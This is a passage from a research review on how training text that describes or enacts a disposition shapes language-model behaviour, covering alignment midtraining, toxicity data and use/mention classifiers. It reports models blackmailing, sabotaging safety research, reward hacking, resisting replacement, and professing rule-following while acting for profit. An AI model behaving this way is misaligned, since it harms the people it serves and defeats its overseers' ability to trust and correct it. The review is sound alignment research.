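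The filter also removed far more than descriptions of bad AI systems. It caught any document that named a company such as OpenAI, and any that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous". It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, including a midtraining document that was a news report about a public discussion of the ethics of military AI. Tice and colleagues chose a broad filter so that they would miss as little as possible. The drop from 44.7% to 30.9% therefore shows that something in this large and mixed body of text mattered, but not that the cause was text depicting AI systems as dangerous.

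When the documents appeared throughout training, those describing good conduct lowered the misaligned share by 36 points, while those describing bad conduct raised it by only 6. The imbalance was far smaller when the documents appeared only in the final 1% of training. Good conduct then lowered the share by 44 points and bad conduct raised it by 29, so the first result alone is weak evidence that good examples are much more powerful than bad ones. The model trained on bad conduct throughout seems to be the exception. Its misalignment fell substantially at the start of midtraining, even though the proportion of documents about bad conduct had not changed, and Tice and colleagues found no explanation.

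After post-training, the same model made misaligned choices 26.9% of the time, compared with 34.9% for the model that had never trained on the documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to find and suppress. This is possible, and they cite other work on toxic text that supports the idea. But the two models that trained on the bad documents late were still about 10 points above the baseline after post-training, so the only evidence for the reversal is a single training run that was already behaving oddly. Adding stories of treacherous AI systems to a corpus to prevent misalignment would be premature until someone replicates the result.

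Good conduct persisted better through post-training, which raised the misaligned share in all three of those models but left it well below the baseline. Tice and colleagues attribute the rise to the subject of their post-training data, which dealt mainly with harmful requests from users rather than with deception or the pursuit of power by AI systems. The effect also persisted after further training on 1.9 million conversations about programming and multiple-choice questions.

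The documents had limited effects on other behavior. They hardly changed the models' answers to questions about the five main personality traits that psychologists use. They also did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful answer starts to behave badly in general. After finetuning on dangerous medical advice or reckless financial tips, the models that had trained on descriptions of good conduct gave answers as extreme as the other models did. The models seem to have learned from the documents a fairly specific expectation about what an AI does when the stakes are high.

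### Well-behaved machines in fiction

Tice and colleagues also tried adding two sets of fiction during midtraining. The first consisted of public-domain novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to add a kind and steadfast AI companion. The second consisted of stories about a virtuous being with an invented name that occurs nowhere else in the training data. At test time, the prompt told the model that it was a being of this kind. The aim was to build a good persona with no history, so that what the rest of the corpus contains about AI would not matter.

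Both sets did much worse than the documents about specific scenarios. The stories with the invented name lowered the share of misaligned choices compared with the ordinary model. However, all the models in this comparison had trained on filtered data, which lowers that share by itself, so the stories may account for only part of the drop.

One might take this as evidence that describing an AI works better than showing one in action. The comparison can't support that, because the two kinds of text differed in too many other ways:

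- The documents dealt with the same scenarios as the test, while the stories mostly had low stakes and quite different plots.
- The documents were short, at about 740 tokens each on average, and almost entirely about the AI's decision. The rewritten novels averaged about 169,000 tokens, most of them about other characters and events.
- In many of the stories the AI was not the main character.
- The stories about the invented being had to establish a new name, whereas the corpus already contained plenty of text about AI assistants.

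Tice and colleagues raise most of these points, and they propose generating stories about the invented being from the same scenarios as the documents. A comparison of describing and enacting text would also require writing each scenario both ways, with the same length and the same name.

### How far these documents only describe

The instructions for generating what Tice and colleagues call "discourse" about AI were more specific than that term suggests. Each document had to discuss a scenario in which an AI takes an action, explain why it did so, and explain why it would not take the alternative. In one sample, an AI called the Monitor checks code for a data centre, finds a subtle security flaw and reports it, even though doing so will bring the Monitor more scrutiny. The text attributes this to the Monitor's aversion to risk.

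The statement that the Monitor reported the flaw is a report of one act, and the statement about its aversion to risk is a description. Neither is an enactment. Another sample, a thriller passage narrated by an AI that has escaped human control, comes closer. The AI considers striking first against its makers, asks itself whether its flourishing really requires their defeat, and decides to examine its goals instead. Its questions are an instance of the caution that the document is meant to teach.

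The test then tells a model that it is an AI, puts it in a similar situation and offers it the same two choices. The documents are much closer to this test than "Pangolin answers in German" was to a reply about the weather. A model could do well by learning that an AI which finds a flaw reports it, without inferring an act from a stated trait. The instructions for generating the documents forbade quoting the options word for word, so the models weren't just matching strings. But the documents are closer to worked examples than to plain descriptions, so their large effects are evidence about a mixture of the two. The documents about Claude's reward hacking are closer to pure description, and they changed behaviour by a few percentage points.

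The difference can't be attributed entirely to the worked choices, because the tests also differed. Hu and colleagues judged the models' written responses, while Tice and colleagues asked for a single letter. Choosing the right letter is easier than behaving well in a long task, and the 6.9-billion-parameter models weren't capable enough for tests that involve tools or long documents. To check that the choices were meaningful, Tice and colleagues gave the scenarios to GPT-5.2. It made misaligned choices less than 1% of the time as a helpful, honest assistant, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. Models also scored much worse after finetuning on harmful advice had made them broadly misaligned. These checks show that the questions separate good conduct from bad, but not that a small model that picks the good option would also act on it.

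The textbook scenarios only partly address the worry that the documents matched the test. They came from a different source, and the effect of the documents about good conduct carried over to them almost completely. But the same language model wrote both groups of scenarios, in the same two-option form and about the same themes, such as deception and avoiding shutdown. The results show that the models had learned more than the answers to particular questions, but not whether documents about AI systems that refuse to seize power would also make a model give more honest feedback on a bad poem.

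Chance variation between training runs is a serious problem for only some of the findings. The published error bars cover only differences between versions of the prompt. However, Tice and colleagues trained six base models on documents about good conduct, three with filtered data and three without, and all six made misaligned choices less than 10% of the time on the article scenarios. Some of these models share an early stage of training, but luck is very unlikely to have produced all six results. No comparable set of results supports the reversal after post-training.

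The doses are harder to defend. A set of nearly 15 million synthetic documents about 2,671 situations is far more concentrated than any natural corpus, and natural text rarely describes AI systems behaving well. In the models from Tice and colleagues, the share of misaligned choices mostly settled early in midtraining, so a smaller dose might have been enough, but nobody has measured how small it could be. The experiments show that descriptions can change behaviour, but so far only the filtered model provides evidence about the effect of the natural amount.

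### Describing a trick and ascribing a trait

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that first trained a model on documents explaining ways to cheat on programming tasks. The documents did not suggest that any AI system cheats. The model then went through reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where those tricks worked, and it learned to use them. Its scores on tests of broader misalignment, such as willingness to sabotage safety research, rose sharply when it began to cheat, so knowing the tricks was apparently not enough to cause the increase.

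By contrast, the hacking set, which stated that Claude hacks, made the model somewhat more deceptive with no encouragement beyond training on format. In terms of personas, a manual of tricks adds to what a character could do, while a claim about Claude changes which character the model takes Claude to be. The contrast is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different models and tests.

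Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, came closer to a controlled comparison. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of 5,400 documents, both favourable to animal welfare. The first set described AI assistants as coming to feel empathy for other species as a by-product of learning to be helpful, honest and harmless. The second described concern for welfare as something that leading institutions had found to work well, and a filter removed any document that mentioned AI. The first set made the model noticeably more compassionate towards animals. It seems to help if the text attributes the disposition to the kind of entity that the model will later have to be. But the second set hardly attributed compassion to anyone, so the experiment doesn't show whether it matters that the text attributes compassion to AI systems in particular, or only that it attributes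 compassion to someone.

In a second experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared a model trained on documents with one trained on conversations in which an assistant gives compassionate answers. The documents mostly describe the disposition, while the conversations enact it. On a test with 26 questions about animals, the model trained on documents scored 76.8% and the one trained on conversations scored 40.4%. However, the first model learned from 5.12 million tokens of documents and the second from only 0.19 million tokens of answers, a ratio of about 27 to 1. Brazilek and Tidmarsh therefore treat the result as a comparison of two training procedures rather than two kinds of text.

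The advantage was also fragile. Both models then trained on ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with animals:

| Unrelated training examples | Documents | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The gap closed because the first model lost much of what it had gained and the second improved by 11 points. The second model improved without any new text about animals, which suggests that the test partly measures skill at answering questions.

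Tice and colleagues, by contrast, found effects that survived more than two million post-training conversations. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the order of training explains the difference, because they gave the documents to a model that was already an assistant. Order can't be the whole reason, since their first experiment started from a base model and supervised finetuning greatly reduced its effect too. The dose is at least as likely an explanation. Even the smallest set from Tice and colleagues had about 500 million tokens, roughly a hundred times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh used. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's first experiment, supervised finetuning reduced compassion but reinforcement learning did not. Another group found the same pattern with documents about reward hacking, in a different model and for a different disposition.

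Some developers of training methods no longer expect the effects of training on descriptions to last without further training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses three stages. The model first trains on documents that describe the rules of a constitution, then on example answers that follow those rules. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which another model checks its answers against the rules.

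## What enacting text teaches, and how a frame changes it

A model that trains on thousands of flattering letters should write more flattery, at least when it continues a letter to a king. The letters' effect on a finished assistant is less obvious, because post-training comes in between and the letters may change how well post-training works.

### Hostile posts in a clean corpus

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied both effects for toxic language, such as insults and slurs. They pretrained copies of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4, a collection of filtered web pages, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, and they trained two models on each mixture. The posts are mostly enacting text, since someone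 who insults people is being hostile and rarely discussing hostility.

The models then continued 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets. Toxigen has harmless and hostile passages about minorities and other groups, and Real Toxicity Prompts has unfinished sentences designed to draw out toxic endings. An automatic rater scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100.

| Correction after pretraining | Toxigen, clean corpus | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean corpus | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
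|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised finetuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Training on better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The first row matches the simple expectation, since the base model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic. But the clean model was still toxic, scoring 41 on Toxigen after training on almost no toxic text, presumably because a hostile passage in the prompt is good evidence that the next words will be hostile too.

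In every other row, the model trained on 4chan posts ended up less toxic than the clean one. On Toxigen the difference was largest for steering, but on Real Toxicity Prompts it was largest for training on better and worse answers. To steer a model, the researchers found the 30 parts of the network where a simple classifier best separated toxic from harmless text, and pushed them away from toxicity while the model wrote.

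The proposed explanation is that a network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so some features share nearly the same direction. Li, Chen and colleagues measure this sharing as follows:

entanglement of feature i = the largest |v_i · v_j| over all other features j

Here v_i is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1. A value of 0 means the feature has its own direction, and a value of 1 means it shares its direction completely with another feature. If toxic text is rare in the corpus, the direction for toxicity might overlap with the one for informal speech, and pushing the model away from insults would also damage casual chat. In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve features, the entanglement of a rare feature dropped sharply as the researchers added data for it. In the real models, the classifiers were more accurate when the model had trained on 4chan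 posts. A model trained on a lot of toxic text apparently represents toxicity more separately from other features, which makes it easier to suppress.

The last row looks better than it is because strong steering also made both models worse at predicting ordinary text. Loss rose from 2.60 to 2.88 in the clean model and from 2.62 to 3.23 in the model trained with 4chan posts. Weak steering allows a fairer comparison because it left the two models with nearly equal losses (2.63 and 2.65). The advantage from 4chan posts was then 20 points on Toxigen but only about 5 on Real Toxicity Prompts. Steered models became more toxic again when 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the corpus. 4chan also differs from filtered web pages in more than its hostility, so some of the benefit may have come from adding informal conversation of any kind.

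This resembles a puzzling result from Tice and colleagues, whose model trained on bad AI conduct throughout behaved better after post-training than the baseline did. The evidence on toxicity is stronger because it comes from tests of several mixtures and several kinds of correction.

Flattery may behave differently. A single word often identifies text as toxic, whereas "Your verses are sublime" could be flattery or honest praise. A model would need to distinguish the two before anyone could suppress flattery without suppressing honest praise. Marks and colleagues' account of internal features for sycophancy suggests that models do represent something like this distinction, but adding flattering letters to the training data might not make the feature cleaner and might just make compliments more common.

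### A label in front of the words

The 4chan posts had no frame. Li, Chen and colleagues also tried two older methods that give every text a very simple frame. One puts a toxicity score before each text, and the other puts a sentence such as "This is a toxic post." In the test, the prompt carries the label for harmless text.

The sentence labels lowered the Toxigen score to 19.0 and the numerical labels lowered it to 22.0, compared with 41.4 for the clean model without any correction. On Real Toxicity Prompts the labels had very little effect, with scores of 30.1 and 28.3 against 31.2. A label can therefore greatly change what a model writes, but it doesn't do so reliably.

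An invented corpus shows why a label should have an effect. Of 1,000 letters to a king, 200 flatter him. If nothing before a letter indicates which kind it is, a model does best to predict flattery 20% of the time, and its average loss on the choice between the two kinds is 0.50. Suppose "A flatterer writes:" is then added before the 200 letters and "A candid subject writes:" before the others. The model can bring that loss close to zero by predicting flattery after the first label and candour after the second. It still learns how to flatter, because the loss on the compliments themselves remains, but the label mainly teaches it when to flatter. In the persona formula, the label becomes part of the context c and changes the weight of each persona.

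An embedded enactment can work in the same way. If a novelist introduces the duke as a practised flatterer and then lets him speak, the introduction helps a model predict the speech. But it probably matters whether the frame comes before or after the quotation, because a model predicts each token only from the tokens before it. If a preacher reads out the flatterer's speech and condemns it afterwards, the condemnation can't help the model predict the speech. The model could learn from the sermon that condemnation tends to follow flattery, but its predictions of the flattering words would be no more tied to a disreputable speaker than if the preacher had not condemned them.

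The tests with labels don't show what a model trained on labelled text does when the prompt has no label. This case is important because users don't put "A candid subject writes:" before their requests.

### Rewriting harmful text as explanation

A developer can also get rid of the enacting words. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, describe how they did this for SafeLM, the 1.7-billion-parameter model that Minder and colleagues used for comparison. They first scored web texts from 0 (safe) to 5 for harmfulness, then made several kinds of new text from the harmful ones:

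- Another language model rewrote texts with scores of 1 to 3 as lectures, podcasts and similar formats that keep the facts and explain what is harmful about the original.
- Texts with scores of 4 and 5 became dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other refuses and gives reasons.
- The dialogues in turn became articles that teach the same moral lessons.

The rewritten texts alone came to over 100 billion tokens. In a rewritten version of the courtier's letter, a teacher might explain that the courtier compared the king to Homer to keep his pension, and that such praise left kings badly informed. The instructions required every sentence to be safe when read by itself, so the teacher could not quote the letter. Framing, by contrast, leaves the courtier's words in the corpus for the model to learn.

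The example Maini and colleagues print is less clear-cut. The original is a web page with a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth. Its caption states what the picture shows, and the rest is mostly standard text from the website. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that it comes from a painful and racist part of the country's history. The original caption doesn't express hatred, so the rewriting turned a bare report into an explanation with a moral judgement. The method changes some enacting text into describing text, but it also changes how existing descriptions treat their subject.

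To measure the effect of each kind of text, the researchers pretrained models on successively richer mixtures and gave them all post-training that included safety data. They then finetuned the models on school mathematics, because even harmless finetuning can weaken a model's refusals. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after this finetuning.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
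|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only texts with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score 0 plus rewritten texts | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |

Removing harmful text made the model slightly worse, which fits the finding about 4chan posts. Adding the rewritten texts then lowered the rate by 10 points, the refusals by another 8.5 and the moral education by another 5. Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain, but its step was the smallest of the three. It also came last, when the rate was already lower, and each step reduced the rate before it by between a fifth and a quarter. The refusals enact the disposition that the developers wanted, while the other two additions mostly describe and explain harm. Neither kind has a clear advantage in these results, and the order in which the researchers added them may account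 for much of the difference in their effects.

SafeLM's training also used a frame. The researchers inserted a special warning tag at random places in harmful passages, up to 5% of their length, without changing the words. The success rate fell to about 8% when the tags were in pretraining, but was about 30% when they appeared only in the later instruction training. A warning therefore seems to work better if it is present while the model is learning the harmful text. During generation, a search procedure can also use the tags by discarding the continuations most likely to lead to one.

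### Good conduct with and without reasons

SafeLM's refusals came with explanations, so its results cannot separate the effect of refusing from the effect of explaining. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two. It studies what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment. In fictional test scenarios, a model acting on its own with tools such as email can protect itself or its goals by doing something unethical. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically in 22% of cases, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

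The researchers finetuned it on several sets of example transcripts:

| Training examples | Tokens | Misaligned conduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

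In both sets of about 30 million tokens, the assistant always refuses the unethical option. To get the ethical reasoning, the researchers generated the replies with added instructions, such as to be open and oppose deception, and deleted those instructions before training. The replies then explained the choice instead of leaving the temptation unmentioned. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions.

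Both sets of transcripts enact good conduct, and the better set also contains description, so their result doesn't show that description beats enactment. In one sample, the assistant writes that it is opposed to deception, which describes its disposition, and that changing the performance data would falsify records, which gives a reason. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the self-description from that of the reason. Part of the gap may also come from how the transcripts were produced. The plain transcripts were the model's own ordinary replies with the bad ones filtered out, so the model was already likely to produce most of them and had little to learn from them. The added instructions produced replies that it would not otherwise have written.

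The result for advice, in the last row, is more surprising. In these transcripts the user has the dilemma, and the assistant only says what it thinks the user should do. Like the reflections in Synthetic Persona Pretraining, the transcripts enact good judgement about someone else's conduct, and it was doubtful whether such judgement would carry over to a model's own actions. Here it did, with a small fraction of the data. The quality of the replies mattered a great deal. In the last step of producing the transcripts, Claude revised each reply to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Without that step, the rate of misaligned conduct was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

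Training on scenarios like those in the test also had a drawback. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on them, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. So a low rate of misbehavior on a test that resembles the training scenarios is weak evidence of a general disposition.

One of the instructions that Kutasov and colleagues used told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. They report in passing that training on well-behaved replies reduced misaligned conduct more when they kept this instruction in front of the replies than when they left it out. The replies were good either way, so the instruction must have changed what the model learned from them. This is plausibly because an honest reply to a ruthless instruction is unexpected, and training therefore has to change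 the model more to make it likely. By the same logic, a flattering reply should do less to make flattery a habit if the prompt asked for it.

### Documents and stories about the constitution

The other half of *Teaching Claude Why* concerns text that resembles pretraining data. The researchers trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters, then on a small set of ordinary conversations. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. This is not evidence that documents are less effective than demonstrations with reasons, which reached 3%. The document experiment used a base model, started from a rate three times as high, and measured only blackmail.

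About 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, contributed a good part of the effect. Adding them to the other documents lowered misaligned conduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although many were about something as ordinary as a difficult conversation. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, stories did much worse than documents about specific scenarios. The stories by Kutasov and colleagues may have worked better because their narrators report how the character thinks and handles its emotions, but the team is unsure what made the difference. Stories with such narrators mix description, reports of acts and embedded enactment.

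Kutasov and colleagues also converted each document into a conversation in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers using the document's information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution more accurately than models trained on the conversations, but the results were closer on open-ended questions about values. The content is almost the same in both formats, but both are describing text, because an assistant that answers "I prefer to tell people the truth" is describing itself.

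Conversations are not always the weaker format. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (McDougall, Conmy and Nanda, 2026) found that finetuning Google's Gemini 3 Flash on chats robustly instilled a set of good traits, which held even in situations unlike the training examples.

### How descriptions change what demonstrations teach

Demonstrations usually fit more than one disposition. Li, Wichers and colleagues tested whether training on documents beforehand can determine which one a model learns. They trained one model on documents that attribute an assistant's tastes in cheese to a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that attribute the same tastes to a liking for American things. They then finetuned both models on the same chats, in which the assistant expresses these tastes, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. The first model went on to prefer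 cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

The same combination worked on agentic misalignment. In the test, a model that handles a company's email discovers that it may be replaced. The documents explained how a model should think about its own replacement, and each demonstration was a simple conversation with one question and one answer.

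| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on either | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written-out reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents alone nor the demonstrations alone came close to the combined result. Models that had trained on the documents also needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations for similar results. With up to 80,000 demonstrations that included reasoning, though, Qwen3 caught up without any documents. Text that describes a disposition may therefore help most when text that enacts it is scarce.

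Li, Wichers and colleagues also isolated the effect of reasons better than the Claude experiments did. They wrote three versions of a specification with the same five rules. One had only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added more detailed rules until it was as long as the version with reasons. All three were tested with the same amount of training data. Both additions reduced misaligned conduct, but they differed most clearly in how often a model twisted its own rules to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did so in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. All three specifications describe the intended conduct, so replacing enactment with description can't explain the gap between 12% and 2%. But the finetuning conversations also followed the specifications, so the reasons may have worked partly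 through those demonstrations.

### When demonstrations contradict the documents

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a few contrary examples can undo this kind of result. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign the crews of trading ships to voyages. The clerks either obey a Charter, which ranks crews by skill, recent work and other criteria, or choose the cheapest quote. Some models trained on documents about clerks who obey the Charter, and others on documents about clerks who maximise profit. All of them then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the Charter's choice was also the cheapest. The reply in each example is purely enacting text, because it is a single line that assigns a crew, and writing that line is the clerk's whole job.

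The researchers tested GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion parameters, on cases where the two motives disagree, and its choices depended on which documents it had been trained on. The model trained on 190 million tokens about the Charter chose the Charter's crew 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the clerk takes the cheaper crew against the Charter, the rate fell to 13%. Increasing the documents to a billion tokens raised it only to 17%. Replacing 2% of the profit model's examples with Charter examples reduced its choice of the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%.

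Meinke and Evans had already found that demonstrations outweigh contrary statements, but the imbalance here is far greater. Some of it must come from position and format, because the examples came last and looked exactly like the test. Enacting text in a pretraining corpus has neither advantage, so it would be wrong to infer that one flattering letter outweighs many articles there.

The model with the contrary examples could still recite the Charter, and in conversation it still claimed to put rules before profit, but when it acted, it put profit first. An evaluator who only asked it about its values would not have noticed the contradiction.

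The type of finetuning also mattered. In a separate experiment with Gemma 4, Baines and colleagues replaced imitation with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task, without letting the model reason first. The Charter documents then made only an 8-point difference, and models with and without them came to prefer the cheapest crew. In earlier experiments on reward hacking and animal welfare, the documents' effects had survived reinforcement learning better than supervised finetuning. The results may differ because this reinforcement learning rewarded answers that either motive could produce. According to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a follow-up to the experiments by Tice and colleagues, also found that the effects tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning.

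### The nearest thing to a matched comparison

None of these experiments changes only whether the text describes or enacts a disposition while keeping content, length and bearer fixed. Another test by Baines and colleagues comes closest. About half of their documents contained worked examples of a clerk's decision, and the other half discussed the clerks' principles in general terms. For one pair of models, the researchers replaced the documents containing worked examples with more general ones, keeping the number of tokens the same. The bearer was an AI clerk in both cases, and the documents came in the same forms. The table shows what Gemma 3 12B chose after 50 million tokens of midtraining and the usual ambiguous finetuning.

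| Midtraining documents | Charter's crew | Cheapest crew |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 22% | 69% |
| Charter, with worked examples | 65% | 29% |
| Charter, general discussion only | 37% | 57% |
| Profit, with worked examples | 12% | 81% |
| Profit, general discussion only | 14% | 79% |

General discussion of the Charter raised obedience to it by 15 points, and the mixture with worked examples raised it by 43. A related test covered two clauses that never affected the finetuning examples. Documents about these clauses, including worked examples, raised obedience from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. Both gains were smaller when the researchers replaced the worked examples with general discussion.

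The experiment does not cleanly separate description from enactment. A worked example in these documents is typically a memo that lists four crews with their figures and explains why one of them gets the voyage. It reports an act and the reasoning behind it, but the memo's author is an auditor, and the clerk hardly speaks. The general documents also contain some cases. One of them explains a tie-break by supposing that one crew has three deferrals this quarter and another has one. The two sets also differed in content, since the worked examples showed how to apply the rules to actual numbers. The experiment therefore compares general description with detailed reports of single acts. Each result in the table comes from one training run.

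For profit, the worked examples made almost no difference. They had less room to make one, because models trained without relevant documents already chose the cheapest crew 69% of the time. But the result also fits the persona account, in which a description works best when the model can already produce the behaviour. Finding the lowest price is familiar, while the Charter is a new procedure with several steps. If this explanation is right, the results for flattery should be closer to those for profit than to those for the Charter.

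## Telling the two kinds apart in a corpus and estimating how common they are

The researchers in these experiments wrote or chose their own documents, so they knew roughly which kind of text each one was. A web corpus isn't labeled this way, and nobody can read trillions of tokens to label them. Estimating how much flattery a corpus contains, as opposed to discussion of flattery, therefore requires a search or a classifier. Both make mistakes, and their error rates differ between the two kinds of text.

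### What a keyword search finds

The quickest method is to search for the name of a disposition and related words, but this finds mostly descriptions. An essay on flattery will almost always use the word "flattery". Flatterers have good reason to avoid it, because praise stops working once they call it flattery, so the search would miss a line like "Sire, this ode surpasses Homer." It would also return some text that neither describes nor enacts flattery, such as an advertisement for a flattering dress. Adding words like "sublime" and "magnificent" to the search would find some flattering letters, but also many sincere reviews.

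Some behaviour has its own vocabulary. A search for slurs finds insults as well as texts that discuss insults. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much harmful text there is in Common Crawl, a largely unfiltered collection of web pages, and in C4 and FineWeb, whose developers removed pages containing certain hateful and sexual words. Harmful sexual pages made up 2.2% of Common Crawl but only 0.5% of C4 and 0.9% of FineWeb. What the paper calls ideological harm, which includes health misinformation, made up a larger share of the filtered corpora, at 0.5% of C4 and 0.6% of FineWeb compared with 0.2% of Common Crawl. Other filters, such as those that removed shopping pages, contributed to these differences. But the pattern makes sense, since pornography has distinctive words while misinformation uses much the same words as accurate articles, and flattery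 is closer to misinformation in this respect.

A keyword count can mix different kinds of text. Tice and colleagues, for example, used a blocklist to remove text about AI. Its 685 terms, which include "Skynet" and "transformer", flagged 9.30% of the pretraining corpus. They aimed to catch all 230 documents about misaligned AI or other hostile non-human minds in a hand-labelled set of 529, while flagging less than 10% of the training data.

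That aim made sense for an experiment that needed such text removed, but the 9.30% figure does not estimate how often the corpus describes badly behaved AI systems. One flagged document is a podcast transcript that combines an advertisement for a networking course with a guest's remarks about war between humans and an equally intelligent species. The same terms would catch a tutorial on language models that ascribes no disposition to anyone. They would also catch a novel in which HAL 9000 speaks, which contains embedded enactment. They would miss a chatbot's fawning reply if somebody had pasted it into a forum without saying where it came from.

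### Models that confused use with mention

Unlike a keyword search, a language model can take context into account. In 2024, Gligorić and colleagues tested how well models distinguish hateful or false posts, which use the offending words, from replies that mention those words to challenge the posts.

| Error | GPT-3.5 Turbo, hate speech | GPT-4, hate speech | GPT-3.5 Turbo, misinformation | GPT-4, misinformation |
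|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took mention for use | 6.8% | 20.0% | 8.1% | 23.4% |
| Took use for mention | 20.0% | 4.4% | 49.8% | 3.9% |

GPT-4 made fewer errors on average, but it classified more than a fifth of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. GPT-3.5 Turbo missed half of the misinformation. The two models would give very different counts for the same corpus, with GPT-4's too high and GPT-3.5 Turbo's too low.

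The confusion also affected content moderation. When asked to detect hate speech or misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies to hateful posts and 10.2% of the replies to false ones. It wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies that it had mistaken for use in the earlier test, compared with 4.5% of the others. Some replies may simply be hard to classify, which would produce errors in both tests. Among replies to misinformation, GPT-4 flagged 25% of those with quotation marks and 10% of those without, perhaps because people tend to use quotation marks when they repeat the harshest words. This suggests that punctuation may be a poor way to find embedded enactments.

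Better prompting fixed much of the problem. Gligorić and colleagues gave GPT-4 a definition of use and mention, told it that mentioning hateful words does not make a text hateful, added examples, and asked it to reason step by step. It then wrongly flagged only 1.6% of the replies to hate speech and 4.2% of the replies to misinformation. It also caught slightly less of the real hate speech (77.6%, down from 80.0%) and real misinformation (89.6%, down from 92.0%).

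### Newer classifiers

Mendu and colleagues come closest to sorting a web corpus into describing and enacting text. They divide pages on harmful subjects into "topical" pages, which discuss the harm (such as an encyclopedia's history of riots), and "toxic" pages, which promote or commit it (such as a page that stirs up racial hatred). These categories don't match describing and enacting exactly, because a guide to committing fraud counts as toxic even if it enacts nothing.

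They wrote a long prompt for GPT-4 Omni, a later OpenAI model, and tested it on 491 web pages that two experts had labelled. Of the pages the model called toxic, 87% were toxic (its precision), and it found 79% of all the toxic pages (its recall). Perspective, an older toxicity classifier, had a precision of 80% and a recall of 51%. With the same prompt, recall fell to 23% on Google's Gemma 2 27B and to 3% on a version of DeepSeek's R1, so anyone who runs a published prompt on a different model needs to test it again.

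The prompt did particularly poorly on hate and violence, with a precision of 73% and a recall of 61%. Mendu and colleagues attribute this to pages that report someone's hateful statements without endorsing them (embedded enactments). They also trained a much smaller and cheaper model, HarmFormer, on labels from the prompt. Its overall precision of 88% and recall of 81% look slightly better than the prompt's, but the test labels also came from the prompt, so these figures measure how closely HarmFormer matches the prompt's labels. On hate and violence, HarmFormer's precision was only 59% and its recall 44%, and many of its false positives were again pages that reported hateful statements without endorsing them.

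Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, built a stricter test in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. It pairs sentences such as "She was called [slur]" and "Calling a woman [slur] is wrong", and a classifier gets credit for a pair only if it labels both correctly. On the pairs that share a slur, the best simple model labeled about 93% of sentences correctly but got both sentences right in only 82% of pairs. A frontier language model labeled all 416 sentences in the full test correctly. Yadav and Bhardwaj call this an optimistic ceiling, because the model had already been exposed to the test's design and the sentences all came from 40 templates. Some of the labels are also debatable, since "She was called [slur]" reports an insult without insulting anyone, and the model marked such sentences as borderline.

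Current models probably do better on ordinary web pages than GPT-4 did in 2024, but a perfect score on clean templates is weak evidence of how much better. A researcher who wants to count flattery in a corpus still has to measure the classifier's errors on that corpus.

### A labelling procedure

The following steps would give a researcher what she needs to count either kind of text.

1. Draw a random sample of documents from the corpus. If the disposition is rare, collect a separate set of likely examples for training the classifier.
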